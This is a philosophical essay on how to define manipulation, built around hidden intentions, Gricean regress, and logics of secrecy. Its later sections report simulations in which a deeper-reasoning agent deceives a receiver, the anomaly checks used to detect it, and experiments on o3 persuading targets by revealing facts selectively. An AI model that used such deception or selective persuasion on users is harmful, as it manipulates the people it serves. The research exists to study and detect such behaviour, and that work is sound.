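Those who define manipulation by intention can accept much of this. Cohen points out that Baron's reckless manipulator and Manne's Joan both intend to influence other people, even if they wouldn't describe their behavior as manipulation. Klenk's manipulators are also trying to get what they want. The disagreement is therefore about whether a manipulator must also have an intention about the target's state of mind, such as intending her to make a mistake or fail to notice something. Someone who thinks so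 can say that Joan is inconsiderate rather than manipulative, or that she has an intention she won't admit to herself.

A better objection is that some manipulators are not careless. Nadia chose the newspaper report because it would show Tom a reason to turn down the job, and because he would have ignored the same reason from her. She would not have planted a misleading report. Michael speaks in a flat voice so that Rachel can consider his advice on its merits. Both take care that the other person sees the relevant reasons, so they don't seem careless in Klenk's sense. Yet both plan to get their way by hiding what they are doing from the other person. If that is manipulation, then manipulation doesn't require carelessness.

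Klenk's account may also count too much as manipulation. Cohen objects to a related definition by Gorin because a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder doesn't work by giving her reasons, yet nobody would call it manipulative. Klenk could answer that the pat reveals that she has a friend, which is a reason to feel better. But people smile at shop assistants every day without intending to reveal any such reason. Klenk accepts that lovers and friends often manipulate one another harmlessly, so he might not mind counting some of these smiles as manipulation.

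### Surprise parties and tact

Nadia and Michael suggest that a hidden intention may be enough for manipulation even if it isn't necessary. But people hide intentions for many innocent reasons. Suppose Nadia invites Tom for a quiet drink when twenty of his friends are waiting to celebrate his birthday. She intends him not to recognise her plan, because the surprise depends on it. Most people would hesitate to say she had manipulated him.

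A condition proposed by Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps to explain why. He counts it as manipulation to change what someone does by steps that work only because she doesn't know about them. If Tom likes parties, he would have come anyway, and Nadia's secrecy only preserves the surprise. If he hates parties and would have stayed at home, he comes only because of her secrecy, and the invitation begins to look manipulative.

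A tactful remark can meet Strudler's condition even though it would be harsh to call it manipulation. A host who sees that her guest is exhausted may say that she is tired herself and would like to go to bed. Her remark works only because he doesn't know that she is thinking of him. If he knew, he would politely insist on staying up.

Cohen applies the word to a similar case. Isaac was proud of his carpentry before he had a stroke, and now he feels worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and was about to buy one at her favourite shop. Instead she tells Isaac that she needs one and starts to say that she remembers his work, and he immediately offers to make it. Isaac thinks she came for help, but she mainly wants to help him. Cohen thinks that Nicole manipulated Isaac by playing on his pride and his fondness for her, but that she didn't deceive him, because she really did need a shelf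 and neighbours don't owe one another a full account of their motives.

Nicole differs from the host in that she exploits Isaac's weaknesses. This difference doesn't depend on hiding anything, since the flatterer and the guilt-tripping mother also exploit weaknesses. Cohen therefore has reason to deny that hiding an intention is enough for manipulation.

Cohen's example of a grumpy man is also more awkward for Noggle. A passer-by asks Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He intends to give the passer-by a false belief and hides this intention. The intention to mislead makes him a manipulator on Noggle's definition. Cohen thinks Smith has lied without manipulating anyone. Smith has no interest in how the passer-by thinks and isn't using him in any scheme. Noggle held that lying is a form of manipulation, so he would reject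 the example. People who share Cohen's reaction will want a definition to require more than a hidden intention to mislead.

The definitions give quite different results for the same few cases:

| Case | Hidden intention | Noggle's 1996 definition | D'Ambrosio | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia leaves the page in the printer | Yes | Manipulative, because she wants Tom to think he found it by luck | Doesn't apply, because she says nothing | Not manipulative, because she chose the page to show him a reason |
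| A parent asks the children about camping | No | Not manipulative, unless she thinks it would be a mistake to give in | Not manipulative, because she is open about it | Manipulative |
| Nadia invites Tom to a "quiet drink" | Yes | Manipulative, because she wants him to believe something false | Not manipulative if he likes parties | Manipulative, because the pretext doesn't show him his real reasons for coming |
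| Smith says "No clue!" | Yes | Manipulative | Manipulative if he tries to sound helpful | Manipulative |

### Doing without a definition

Results like these have led Cohen to doubt that anyone can define manipulation. He gives two versions of a story about David, who wants to go out with a friend of Dina's. In the first, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there, while secretly hoping that she will bring her friend. In the second, Dina is attracted to David, and he approaches her and gives her the same advice with the same hope. Cohen finds manipulation only in the second version. He concludes that people must already have a sense of what manipulation is before they can apply a definition correctly.

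There may be a simpler explanation. In the second version, David knows that Dina will be pleased that he, of all people, wants her at the party. If he is counting on this while wanting her to think that he is relying only on the useful people, he does what Grice's prohibitive clause forbids. In the first version, he has no such pleasure to exploit. The two stories therefore differ in what David may be hiding, even though his ulterior motive is the same. They show that a definition based on hidden intentions has to specify which ones matter, not that any such definition must fail.

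Cohen himself proposes that manipulation is a cluster concept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, he thinks people call an influence manipulative when it seems apt to describe the influence as operating a person like a mechanism. Several features make this description more apt, including getting into the target's head, exploiting weaknesses and not being transparent, but no set of these features is necessary and sufficient. Hiddenness then counts towards manipulation but doesn't determine whether an influence is manipulative, which fits both the camping trip and the surprise party.

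This flexibility makes the proposal difficult to test. If two people disagree about whether Nicole manipulated Isaac, they can use the cluster to choose which features to discuss, but not to decide how many are enough. Noggle thinks philosophers should give up on a single definition only after a serious attempt to find one. *Manipulation*, an editorial by De Marco and Davies in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, announced an exchange of four articles between Noggle and the cluster's proponent for September 2026. Four other philosophers are to comment on the exchange in an issue scheduled for March 2027.

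### Whether manipulation is always wrong

People disagree about surprise parties partly because some treat "manipulative" as a criticism. If manipulation is wrong by definition, any definition that counts an innocent surprise party as manipulation must be mistaken. But if manipulation can be harmless, Nadia may have manipulated Tom into having a nice evening. The philosopher Allen Wood argues for keeping moral judgements out of the definition, so that people can cite facts about what someone did as reasons to condemn or approve of it.

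A definition that leaves out moral judgement still has to fit with some view of when manipulation is wrong. The encyclopedia entry describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few people would say he should have let the bomb explode. One view is that the manipulation still counts against what he did but saving lives matters more, so he should have used an honest method if he had one that would work. Another view is that manipulating a terrorist in such circumstances isn't wrong at all, so he would have no moral reason to prefer the honest method.

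Baron combines these views. She holds that there is always a presumption against manipulation, but that circumstances can cancel it. Misdirection in a football match, for example, may need no excuse. In other cases manipulation remains objectionable, but something more important outweighs the objection. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use it to put one another at ease. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that when manipulating someone wrongs them, it does so by violating some other right.

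In 1996, Noggle thought that manipulation degrades its target because the manipulator tries to defeat her aims as someone who reasons and cares about things. He allowed that putting a person into a worse state of mind might sometimes be permissible if it is the only way to get her into a better one. On the Mistake Account, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. That explanation seems too weak for the case of the page in the printer. Tom's only mistake is to think that he found the page by luck, and this does him no harm. If he later learned the truth, he might be grateful for the warning but still resent how Nadia gave it.

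Massimo Renzo's explanation, which the entry discusses, fits the case better. He argues that someone who manipulates you for your own good still imposes an end on you, even if that end is for you to get what you want. Tom had grown tired of Nadia's advice and might have refused to hear more. By hiding that the page came from her, she denied him the chance to refuse.

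## Whether the regress returns when manipulation is defined by a hidden intention

If a large class of influence is manipulative because the manipulator hides an intention, a definition has to specify which intention is hidden. Specifying it could start the same regress that arises in Grice's analysis of meaning.

Martin, a financial adviser, wants his client Irene to buy into a fund. He has a memo that sets out the case for it, and everything in the memo is true. But Irene knows that advisers earn commission, and she discounts whatever they recommend. Here are three ways he could get the memo to her:

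- Version A: Martin slips the memo among the magazines in his waiting room. Irene finds it, supposes that somebody left it there by accident, and buys. He intends her not to realise that he wants her to buy, so he hides I1.
- Version B: He does the same, but leaves a sticky note on the memo that reads "Put this where Irene will see it." She realises that he is trying to get her to buy and assumes that he forgot to remove the note. She concludes that he must think very highly of the fund to go to such trouble. Martin planned all of this. He has I2, because he intends her to recognise I1, but he hides I2.
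- Version C: He hands her the memo and tells her that she should buy.

### Why no fixed level will do

The simplest definition would require a manipulator to hide I1. It correctly includes version A and excludes version C, but it misses version B, in which Martin wants Irene to see what he is after. Yet version B is more calculating than version A, since Irene trusts what she has learned because she believes she has caught him out.

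Martin can also get round a definition that requires a manipulator to hide either I1 or I2. In version D, he leaves the sticky note on the memo and has his assistant tell Irene, as if in confidence, that he left it there on purpose and hopes she will take it for an oversight. Irene decides that his firm won't let him recommend the fund and that this is his roundabout way of doing so. She now recognises both I1 and I2, as Martin intended. He hides only I3, the intention that she recognise I2. If the definition named I3 too, Martin could have a second colleague tell Irene that he had sent the assistant, and he would then be hiding I4.

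A schemer whose plans are consistent hides exactly one intention in the series, the highest one he has. If that intention is higher than I1, the simplest definition doesn't cover him. Martin can't hide I2 unless he has it, and I2 is the intention that Irene recognise I1. If he also intended her not to recognise I1, he would be working against himself. The same reasoning applies to each higher intention.

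So no fixed level is enough to define manipulation, just as no fixed number of intentions was enough to define meaning. But each finite list of intentions for meaning was too broad because it let in some schemers, whereas each fixed-level definition of manipulation is too narrow because it leaves some out.

### Some level and every level

The remedy is to leave the level unnamed. Let Rec(Iₙ) mean that the target recognises Iₙ. Two rules generate the whole series:

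I₁ = Int[the target responds]

Iₙ₊₁ = Int[Rec(Iₙ)]

A person's influence is then covert if he has some intention in the series and intends the target not to recognise it:

∃n ( Iₙ ∧ Int[¬Rec(Iₙ)] )

The number n is 1 in version A, 2 in version B and 3 in version D, and in version C there is no such number. The condition is finite although it doesn't fix n. Similarly, a boat leaks if there is a hole somewhere in its hull, and one can understand this without knowing where the hole is. D'Ambrosio's definition of manipulative speech as "covertly strategic" doesn't specify a level either.

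Covertness also requires few intentions. Martin needs only two in version A, that Irene buy and that she not recognise this intention, and four in version D. But if openness means having I1, I2, I3 and so on, an open speaker needs infinitely many.

If "he hides some intention" is a finite condition, then so is "he hides no intention". Openness is therefore just as easy to state, and Recanati's ban on conflicting intentions relies on this. But a definition of meaning can't consist only of a ban, because someone who is asleep hides no intentions but doesn't mean anything either. A definition of manipulation avoids this difficulty because hiding an intention is something the manipulator does, and a single hidden intention at any level is enough.

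Limits on what people can follow left the number of intentions in Grice's analysis uncertain, but they don't change the definition of manipulation, which is the same for everyone from a child to a chess champion. Suppose Irene is too impatient to listen to the assistant, and Martin knows it. Then he can't form the plan in version D, so he has one fewer way to manipulate her.

### Turning Grice's prohibition into a condition

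Grice's clause against hidden reliance can also become a condition for manipulation. Instead of forbidding any premise E that the speaker wants the audience to rely on while thinking he intends otherwise, the definition requires one:

∃E ( Int[Rely(E)] ∧ Int[Bel[Int[¬Rely(E)]]] )

Version B meets this condition. Irene relies on the premise that Martin wants her to buy, and he wants her to think that he meant her to miss it. Version A doesn't meet it. Irene relies on what the memo says about the fund, but Martin doesn't want her to think that he would rather she ignored it. He wants her not to think about his intentions at all, like the man who leaves the handkerchief for the detective. To include them both, one can weaken the second half, so that the manipulator need only intend the target not to recognise what he wants her to rely on:

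∃E ( Int[Rely(E)] ∧ Int[¬Rec(Int[Rely(E)])] )

This version has no numbers. E can be a premise about the fund, about Martin's wishes, or about what Martin wants Irene to think of his wishes.

The hidden-intention definition also covers people who hide something outside the series I1, I2, I3, as the host does when he throws the five-pound note. Martin could do something similar by handing Irene the memo openly, just after reminding her how much he helped when her father died. He wants her gratitude to influence her decision and hopes she won't notice that he wants this, but he hides nothing else about his recommendation.

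The two conditions give different results when a hidden intention plays no part in influencing someone. Suppose Martin is sure that the figures alone will persuade Irene, so he leaves the sticky note on the memo only for his own amusement. He still hides I2, so his influence is covert by the first condition. But he doesn't intend her to rely on anything she learns from the note, so the second condition excludes his case. The same gap was a weakness in Grice's definition of meaning, but it looks more like an advantage in a definition of manipulation, because the note doesn't help Martin influence her.

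Neither condition covers every secret. In version C, Martin might openly recommend a fund that pays him double commission and hope that Irene won't find out about the money. He hides no intention in the series, and he doesn't want her to rely on the commission. Johnson (2016), in *Cooperation with Multiple Audiences*, explains how a conversation can run smoothly despite such motives. She distinguishes communicative cooperation, which requires people to follow Grice's rules of conversation and share enough immediate aims to keep talking, from ultimate cooperation, which requires them to want the same outcome. In Grice's own example, two people mend a car together, although each may plan to drive off in it and leave the other stranded.

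Anyone who thinks Martin's silence about the commission is manipulative can start the series from a different intention. I1 would then be his intention to earn the commission through her purchase, which he hides. But the definition must then specify which of a person's purposes can start a series, and counting levels does not solve that problem.

### Whether the hiding must itself be hidden

The regress might return in another way. Martin's scheme in version A would fail if Irene knew that he was hiding his wish that she buy. So it seems he must also hide the fact that he is hiding it, then hide that fact too, and so on. If each step required a separate intention, manipulation would require as many intentions as openness does.

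But Irene can't recognise that Martin is hiding this wish without recognising that he has it. So as long as she hasn't recognised the wish, she hasn't recognised his concealment of it, or his concealment of that concealment. Martin doesn't need a separate intention to keep each further concealment hidden.

Aldini, Fazio and colleagues (2024), in *The Logical Art of Keeping a True Secret*, prove a result of this kind. In their logic, a person a keeps φ secret from another person b when three things hold. She knows φ, she believes that b doesn't know it, and she intends φ to be true without b's knowing it. Writing B for belief and Int for intention:

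S(a, b, φ) = K(a, φ) ∧ B(a, ¬K(b, φ)) ∧ Int(a, φ ∧ ¬K(b, φ))

Suppose b knows that a is keeping φ secret from him. By definition, a knows φ, so b knows that a knows φ. Whatever a person knows is true, so b can conclude that φ is true, and he therefore knows φ. Nobody can know that someone is keeping φ from him without knowing φ. Aldini and colleagues also prove that keeping φ secret is equivalent to keeping its secrecy secret, and that nobody can intend another person to know that she is keeping φ from him.

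If φ is the proposition that Martin wants Irene to buy, the equivalence applies to his secret, then to the secrecy of that secret, and so on without end. This series is harmless, like the one about snow being white. Its first member guarantees all the others, so a definition of manipulation needs a clause only for the first.

The equivalence depends partly on an idealisation. In this logic, people intend everything that follows logically from what they intend. Real people don't, and Martin has probably never formed an intention about the secrecy of the secrecy of his wish. But if his plan works, the further concealment comes with it, and he would wreck the plan by trying to reveal the concealment. The logic also allows for the plan failing because b already knows the secret, just as an intention can be hidden, in the sense used here, even if the target has seen through it.

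The argument assumes that Irene would learn exactly what Martin is hiding, but she might learn only that he is hiding something. The receptionist could tell her, "There's more to that memo than he's letting on." Irene may even know which question he won't answer. If he tells her that his firm forbids him to say whether he favours the fund, she knows that he is concealing his opinion, but not what it is.

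Aldini and colleagues can't express this kind of knowledge in their formulas, which always specify the secret. But they mention a related case from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, in which someone shows that she holds a secret key without revealing anything else about it. The other party learns that there is a secret and who holds it, but not what it is.

It seems better not to define manipulation as requiring the manipulator to conceal even the fact that he is hiding something. Knowing that someone is hiding something gives a person a chance to be careful, but she can still be manipulated. If Irene shrugs off the receptionist's warning and buys for the reasons Martin had planned, he has still manipulated her, though he ran a greater risk of failing. Many people who buy a used car know that the seller has tricks, and the tricks work on them anyway. Blind trials offer some support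 for the requirement, since patients know that the doctors won't tell them which pill they are taking, and few people would say that the doctors manipulate them. But the patients have agreed to the secrecy, and Irene hasn't.

Even if one added this requirement, it would not start a new regress. Somebody who knows that Martin is hiding the fact that he has a secret already knows that he has one, so a single extra clause would cover every further layer of concealment.

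### Insinuation and deniability

Insinuation is a useful test because the speaker wants her intention to be noticed, yet Strawson held that the audience is meant to "suspect, but not more than suspect" it. On his description, she seems to hide I1.

Witek resolves this tension for some cases by moving the concealment up one level. In one example, Sally and Harry are on a bench when they see John get off a bus. Sally remarks that this is the third time that week she has seen him get off near Maria's place. She wants Harry to believe that John and Maria are having an affair, and wants him to see that she wants this. But she acts as if she doesn't care whether he picks up the hint. Harry gets the idea without being sure that she meant him to. If he challenges her, she can deny it, and he may well believe her.

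Sally has I1 and I2 and hides I2, so n is 2, as in Martin's version B. Witek gives separate conditions for this kind of insinuation and for acts that hide I1, but the condition that leaves n open covers both.

However, Irene mistakenly thinks that Martin forgot the sticky note, whereas Harry is only unsure. A person who is unsure about an intention still hasn't recognised it, and Sally only needs Harry to be unsure. Her influence is therefore covert, although some philosophers would require more than this to call it manipulation.

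Other speakers can deny what they meant without hiding anything from the listener. A driver stopped for speeding asks the police officer, "Is there any way we can settle this right now?" Witek thinks that the officer would regard a denial as a blatant lie but might be unable to prove that the driver had offered a bribe. If so, the driver may want the officer to recognise the offer and to recognise that he was meant to recognise it. The driver then hides no intention from the officer at any level. A corrupt officer who takes the money knows what the driver wants and how he is trying to get it, and nobody would say that the driver had manipulated him into taking it. Deniability is therefore weak evidence of a hidden intention, since the speaker may only have been careful about what anyone could prove.

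### Speaking to two audiences

The driver does want his meaning to be unclear to someone. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, explain his choice of words by his uncertainty about the officer, since a corrupt officer may accept a veiled bribe and an honest one may ignore it. Johnson objects that a driver who really implies an offer must intend the officer to recognise it, so the offer can't be unclear to the officer he intends it for. She proposes that he has more than one audience in mind. Some officers will take the hint and some won't, and a jury will also have to interpret his words if the case goes to court.

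This changes what the driver can expect from hinting:

| | Pinker's model | Johnson: the officer takes the hint | Johnson: the officer misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest officer | Ticket | Arrest | Ticket |
| Dishonest officer | Driver pays the bribe and goes free | Driver pays the bribe and goes free | Ticket |

In Johnson's model, the jury convicts the driver if it understands his hint and acquits him if it takes his words literally. He may therefore be open with the officer but hide from the jury that he chose his words partly to mislead it.

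A definition of manipulation must require that the manipulator hide his intention from the person he is trying to influence. The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan describes a father who tells his partner, within their daughter's hearing, that Santa only comes if the children are asleep. He wants the girl to go to bed early without realising that he meant her to hear the remark. He hides this intention from her but not from his partner, whom he isn't trying to influence.

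In another of McGowan's examples, a woman queuing for a nightclub asks her boyfriend for a cigarette, although she knows he has none, so that the smoker behind them will offer her one. She doesn't care whether the smoker realises that this is her aim. She influences the smoker without announcing her intention, but she doesn't hide it, so the definition rightly doesn't count this as manipulation.

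Johnson also describes a film scene that shows how hiding something differs from hiding that there is anything to hide. Four friends want to talk about sex in front of a three-year-old girl, so they ask one another how often they "color". Johnson points out that if they had talked about having noodles for arms, the girl would probably have noticed something strange and asked about it. Whispering or changing languages would also have kept the subject from her, but anyone who felt entitled to join in might have found it rude. All of these methods would hide the subject, but only a word as ordinary as "color", which took some ingenuity to find, also keeps the girl from noticing that the friends are hiding something.

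### How many levels a formal definition contains

Computer scientists have tried to define manipulation precisely enough for a program to reason about it. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) defines a manipulator as someone who deliberately makes another person serve his purposes "while making sure to conceal" this from the victim. Its logic distinguishes what a person deliberately brings about from everything his actions lead to. If a man crashes his car for the insurance money and someone dies, he deliberately brought about the crash but not the death.

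Let E(j, φ) mean that j's actions lead to φ, and D(i, p) that i deliberately brings about p. In the basic form of manipulation, the following holds for some ψ:

D( i, E(j, φ) ∧ ¬K(j, D(i, E(j, φ))) ∧ ψ )

If i is Martin, j is Irene and φ is her owning a share of the fund, Martin deliberately brings it about that she buys a share and that she doesn't know he is deliberately getting her to buy it. The symbol ψ stands for anything else he brings about at the same time.

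The formula contains one level of concealment. The manipulator must hide only that he is bringing about the victim's action, which corresponds to hiding I1. Leturc and Bonnet list eight forms of manipulation, none of which adds a level. The forms differ in whether the manipulator causes or prevents an action, whether that action is deliberate, and whether he keeps the victim from knowing or from believing what he is doing. A later article on the same logic, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), also requires the manipulator to conceal only his effect on the victim.

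Version A fits the formula well. It resembles an example in which an online seller tells a customer that she can trust him and is free to check what he says. He is building her trust to make the sale. But she can't tell this apart from a case where she trusts him and buys without his deliberately influencing her, so she doesn't know what he is doing.

Version B doesn't fit, because Irene knows Martin is getting her to buy. It satisfies the formula for coercion, in which someone deliberately gets another person to act deliberately and makes sure she knows it. Leturc and Bonnet illustrate coercion with a robber who points a gun at his victim. They describe it as influence by pressure, but the formula doesn't require pressure, so a successful open recommendation like the one in version C can satisfy it too.

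The formula also has a technical gap, because in this logic a person who deliberately brings about a whole doesn't necessarily bring about each part deliberately. Someone can deliberately eat a cake with hazelnuts, for example, without deliberately eating the hazelnuts. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that Martin deliberately brings about the purchase itself, and Irene might not know that he does simply because it isn't true. Requiring the purchase and the concealment to be separate deliberate effects would close the gap.

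The logic can describe deeper schemes, because its operators can be nested. To represent what Martin hides in version B, one can write:

D( i, ¬K(j, D(i, K(j, D(i, E(j, φ))))) )

Here he makes sure Irene doesn't know that he is deliberately letting her know what he is up to. Version D needs a longer formula of the same kind. The language cannot express "at some level" in general, but Leturc and Bonnet assume that the agents can reason only about a finite set of formulas. One could therefore join the formulas for every level in that set with "or" into a single finite formula.

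Leturc and Bonnet acknowledge that using a finite set has a drawback. Even a proof that nobody is manipulating anybody by means of the formulas in the set doesn't rule out manipulation, because an agent may be considering a formula outside it. An observer who can follow only two levels of concealment would recognise versions A and B as manipulation but would find nothing wrong with version D.

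## How deeply a manipulator must model the target's reasoning

A target, like an observer, may be unable to follow the deeper levels of a scheme. This suggests that manipulating someone may simply mean taking advantage of thinking further ahead than they do, with no need for hidden intentions. Computer scientists have made this idea precise enough to simulate, and psychologists have measured how far ahead people can think.

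### Two kinds of depth

Depth of modelling is the number of layers of "she thinks that I think that ..." that someone represents when predicting another person. It differs from the number of embedded intentions in a plan. Suppose a footballer has taken every penalty this season to the left. She reasons that the goalkeeper knows this, that he knows she knows, and that he will therefore expect her to switch, so she shoots left again. Her reasoning has several layers, but she intends only to score. She isn't trying to change what he expects, or to get him to recognise or miss anything.

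The reverse can't happen, because an embedded intention always requires some modelling. Martin can't intend Irene to recognise his wish unless he can represent her as recognising it. Each version of his scheme therefore sets a minimum number of nested mental states that each of them has to keep track of:

| Martin's scheme | Intention he hides | States Irene must attribute | States Martin must represent |
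|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: the memo among the magazines | I1 | 0 | 2 |
| Version B: the sticky note as well | I2 | 1 | 4 |
| Version D: the assistant's story as well | I3 | 3 | 6 |
| A second colleague's story as well | I4 | 5 | 8 |

In version D, Irene has to realise that Martin intends her to recognise that he intends her to buy. She therefore has to track three mental states: two intentions and the recognition between them. Martin has to plan for her to miss the next intention up, which requires him to track six. From version B onwards, each further level adds two states for each of them, so Martin always has to track three more than Irene.

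### Players who look one step further

In a cognitive hierarchy, every player assumes that the others are exactly one level shallower than itself. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, use such a hierarchy to simulate deception. It starts below zero:

- A player of depth −1 models nobody. It reacts to what others do as if they were part of the scenery.
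- A player of depth 0 assumes that others have depth −1. It can work out from their moves what sort of player they are, but it doesn't consider that they might have beliefs about it.
- A player of depth 1 assumes that others have depth 0, so it can predict what they will come to believe about it.

A player of depth k models others as having depth k−1, and k has no upper limit. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) describes depth 0 as stopping at "I think that", without reaching "I think that you think that I think".

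Alon and colleagues set these players against each other in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything.

Senders of depth −1 come in three types. A random sender picks each offer by chance, whatever the receiver does. The other two start with offers close to zero and raise them after a refusal, but each has a limit. One wants to keep at least a tenth of the money and the other at least half.

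A receiver of depth 0 tries to work out which type it is facing. After each offer it revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(type | all offers) ∝ P(latest offer | type, last reply) × P(type | earlier offers)

The sign ∝ means that the receiver then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose it starts by treating the three types as equally likely, and the first offer is half the money. A random sender makes that offer one time in eleven. If each of the other two would open so generously only once in 200 games, the probability that the sender is random rises from a third to 90 per cent:

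(1/11) ÷ (1/11 + 1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 0.90

The receiver's best response depends on the sender's type. If the sender has a limit, the receiver does best to keep refusing until the offers stop improving. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver does best to accept any offer.

A sender of depth 1 can do the receiver's calculation for itself. It keeps track of the type of receiver it faces and also of b, the receiver's current beliefs about the sender:

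P(type, b | all replies) ∝ P(latest reply | type, b, last offer) × P(type, b | earlier replies)

The sender can also calculate how b would change after any offer it might make. It therefore opens generously, so that the receiver takes it for a random sender, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to offer a tenth as any other amount, so the low offers don't expose the pretence. In the simulations, the receiver kept treating "random" as the most likely type until the end of the game. The sender kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's limit.

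### Noticing without understanding

More evidence would not have helped the receiver. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses a player already has, and this receiver has no hypotheses about senders that model it. To add one, it would have to model a sender that models the receiver, including the receiver's list of hypotheses, so the list would have to contain itself. Alon and colleagues hold that no player in such a hierarchy can generally draw correct conclusions about a deeper one. A receiver that could model depth-1 senders would have depth 2, and a sender of depth 3 could fool it.

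The receiver can't simulate a sender that reasons more deeply than it does, but it can conclude that this sender is none of the types it knows. This resembles Recanati's reply to Sperber and Wilson that a thought can pick something out without containing it.

Alon and colleagues give the receiver two checks for this. One compares the pattern of offers with what each type would typically produce. It uses gzip, a file-compression program, because a run of repeated offers compresses much further than a random series. The other compares the receiver's winnings so far with what it should have won against each type. The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once no types remain, it refuses every further offer, although this costs it money too.

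The deeper sender can predict all of this, so it tries to avoid setting off the alarm. It still poses as a random sender, but it has to vary its offers and make better ones. With the checks in place, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

When Alon and colleagues made the checks strict, the receiver also broke off games with senders that were random. Against the sender with the lower limit, some settings cut the receiver's winnings by more than half. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive alarm to paranoia, in which someone treats harmless behaviour as a sign of deceit.

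Irene could protect herself in the same way, without knowing whether Martin is hiding I2 or I3. If every accident in his office favours his fund, she can take her money elsewhere, though she would sometimes be leaving an adviser who is honest but untidy.

### Exploiting a difference in depth

The ultimatum game suggests a definition on which one person manipulates another if he models her reasoning more deeply than she models his and exploits the difference to influence her. This definition has some appeal because it explains why targets so often fail to see what is happening, and because it replaces the question of which intention someone is hiding with a difference in depth of reasoning, which experimenters can try to measure.

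But someone can model another person's reasoning more deeply than that person models theirs without manipulating them, as good teachers often do. Suppose a pupil thinks that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 because 35 is bigger than 4. His teacher knows this, and she knows he suspects her of asking trick questions. If she asks him directly, he will give whichever answer he thinks she doesn't expect, so she asks whether he would rather have £0.35 or £0.40. She has thought about what he thinks she is thinking, while he has never wondered how she sees him, and her choice of question depends on that difference. Yet if he asked why she had used money, she could tell him and the lesson would work just as well.

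Alon and colleagues don't treat depth as sufficient for deception either. They call a sender's policy deceptive if it serves the sender at least as well as any alternative, gives the receiver a false belief about the sender and leads the receiver to act in the sender's favour. Greater depth makes a player able to deceive, but whether it has a motive to do so depends on the game. Alon and colleagues note that when players share a goal, a deeper player has no incentive to hide or falsify anything and often uses its advantage to pass on information.

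Another of their games contains a different kind of counterexample. Two players choose moves without knowing each other's choice, and whatever one wins the other loses. One player knows which of two payoff tables is in force, and the other has to infer it. A depth-1 player who knows the table bluffs by making the moves that would suit the other table. An opponent of depth 0 believes the bluff and loses four points a round. An opponent of depth 2 sees through it and wins two points a round, because the bluffer can't model an opponent who understands it and so attributes its losses to chance. The depth-2 player is exploiting a difference in depth, but it does so by refusing to believe a bluff, and it would be odd to call that manipulating the bluffer.

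Manipulation also doesn't require the manipulator to model the target more deeply than the target models the manipulator. A shop assistant who tells every customer that the coat makes them look ten years younger needs no model of any particular customer. Some customers will have thought about her more than she has about them. They know that she earns commission and that she said the same to the last person, but they buy the coat anyway. John solves the maths problem for Dan even though he knows exactly why Dan is flattering him. The students who conditioned Skinner to lecture from the hallway only needed to know that he liked attention.

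The definition could require that the influence would fail if the target modelled the manipulator equally deeply. That excludes the teacher, whose lesson would still work, and still includes Martin's memo among the magazines. However, it nearly requires a hidden intention, because Irene would learn what Martin intends by modelling him more deeply. It still leaves out the flatterer whose customers know what she is doing. Depth is better understood as something that helps people carry out certain manipulative plans, much as a good memory helps people lie.

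### Persuading people without finding out what they think

If manipulation consisted in exploiting greater depth of reasoning, the most dangerous persuaders would be those with the best models of other minds. Alon and colleagues warn that language models with a strong "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, might use it to manipulate their users. But experiments by another group suggest that a model can be very persuasive while making little effort to find out what its target thinks.

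*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a persuasion game called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example about AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them and at first prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want. If the target learns two particular facts, it will choose the persuader's proposal. If it learns everything, it will choose a third proposal, which the persuader doesn't want either. The persuader therefore has to tell the truth selectively, much like Martin when he recommends the fund without mentioning his commission.

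The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in the revealed condition, but has to find out by asking in the hidden condition. The target is a simple program that answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing and always chooses the proposal that looks best on the facts it has. It takes everything at face value and doesn't model the persuader, so a persuader who works out what the target knows and wants needs only depth 0.

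Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two spoil the plan and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then hitting both useful ones. The product is highest when n is 6, at about 7.5 per cent.

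Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, compared people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Their first experiment used the program as the target. In the second, human targets played the part, with values that the experimenters assigned to them. In the third, human targets acted on their own values, which the experimenters had estimated from a survey. The persuaders succeeded in these percentages of games:

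| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 29 | 6 | 22 | 65 |
| People with assigned values | 34 | 51 | 35 | 66 |
| People with their own values | 37 | 43 | 54 | 94 |

When the target was a program, o3 easily beat human persuaders if it could see the target's mental states, but did no better than chance if it had to discover them. With human targets, it did at least as well as the human persuaders in every condition, but its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions, so the two hidden conditions don't show that it was better than people. The samples were also small. The 94 per cent figure comes from 18 games, and in each experiment with human targets the experimenters discarded many games because the target's first choice didn't fit their values.

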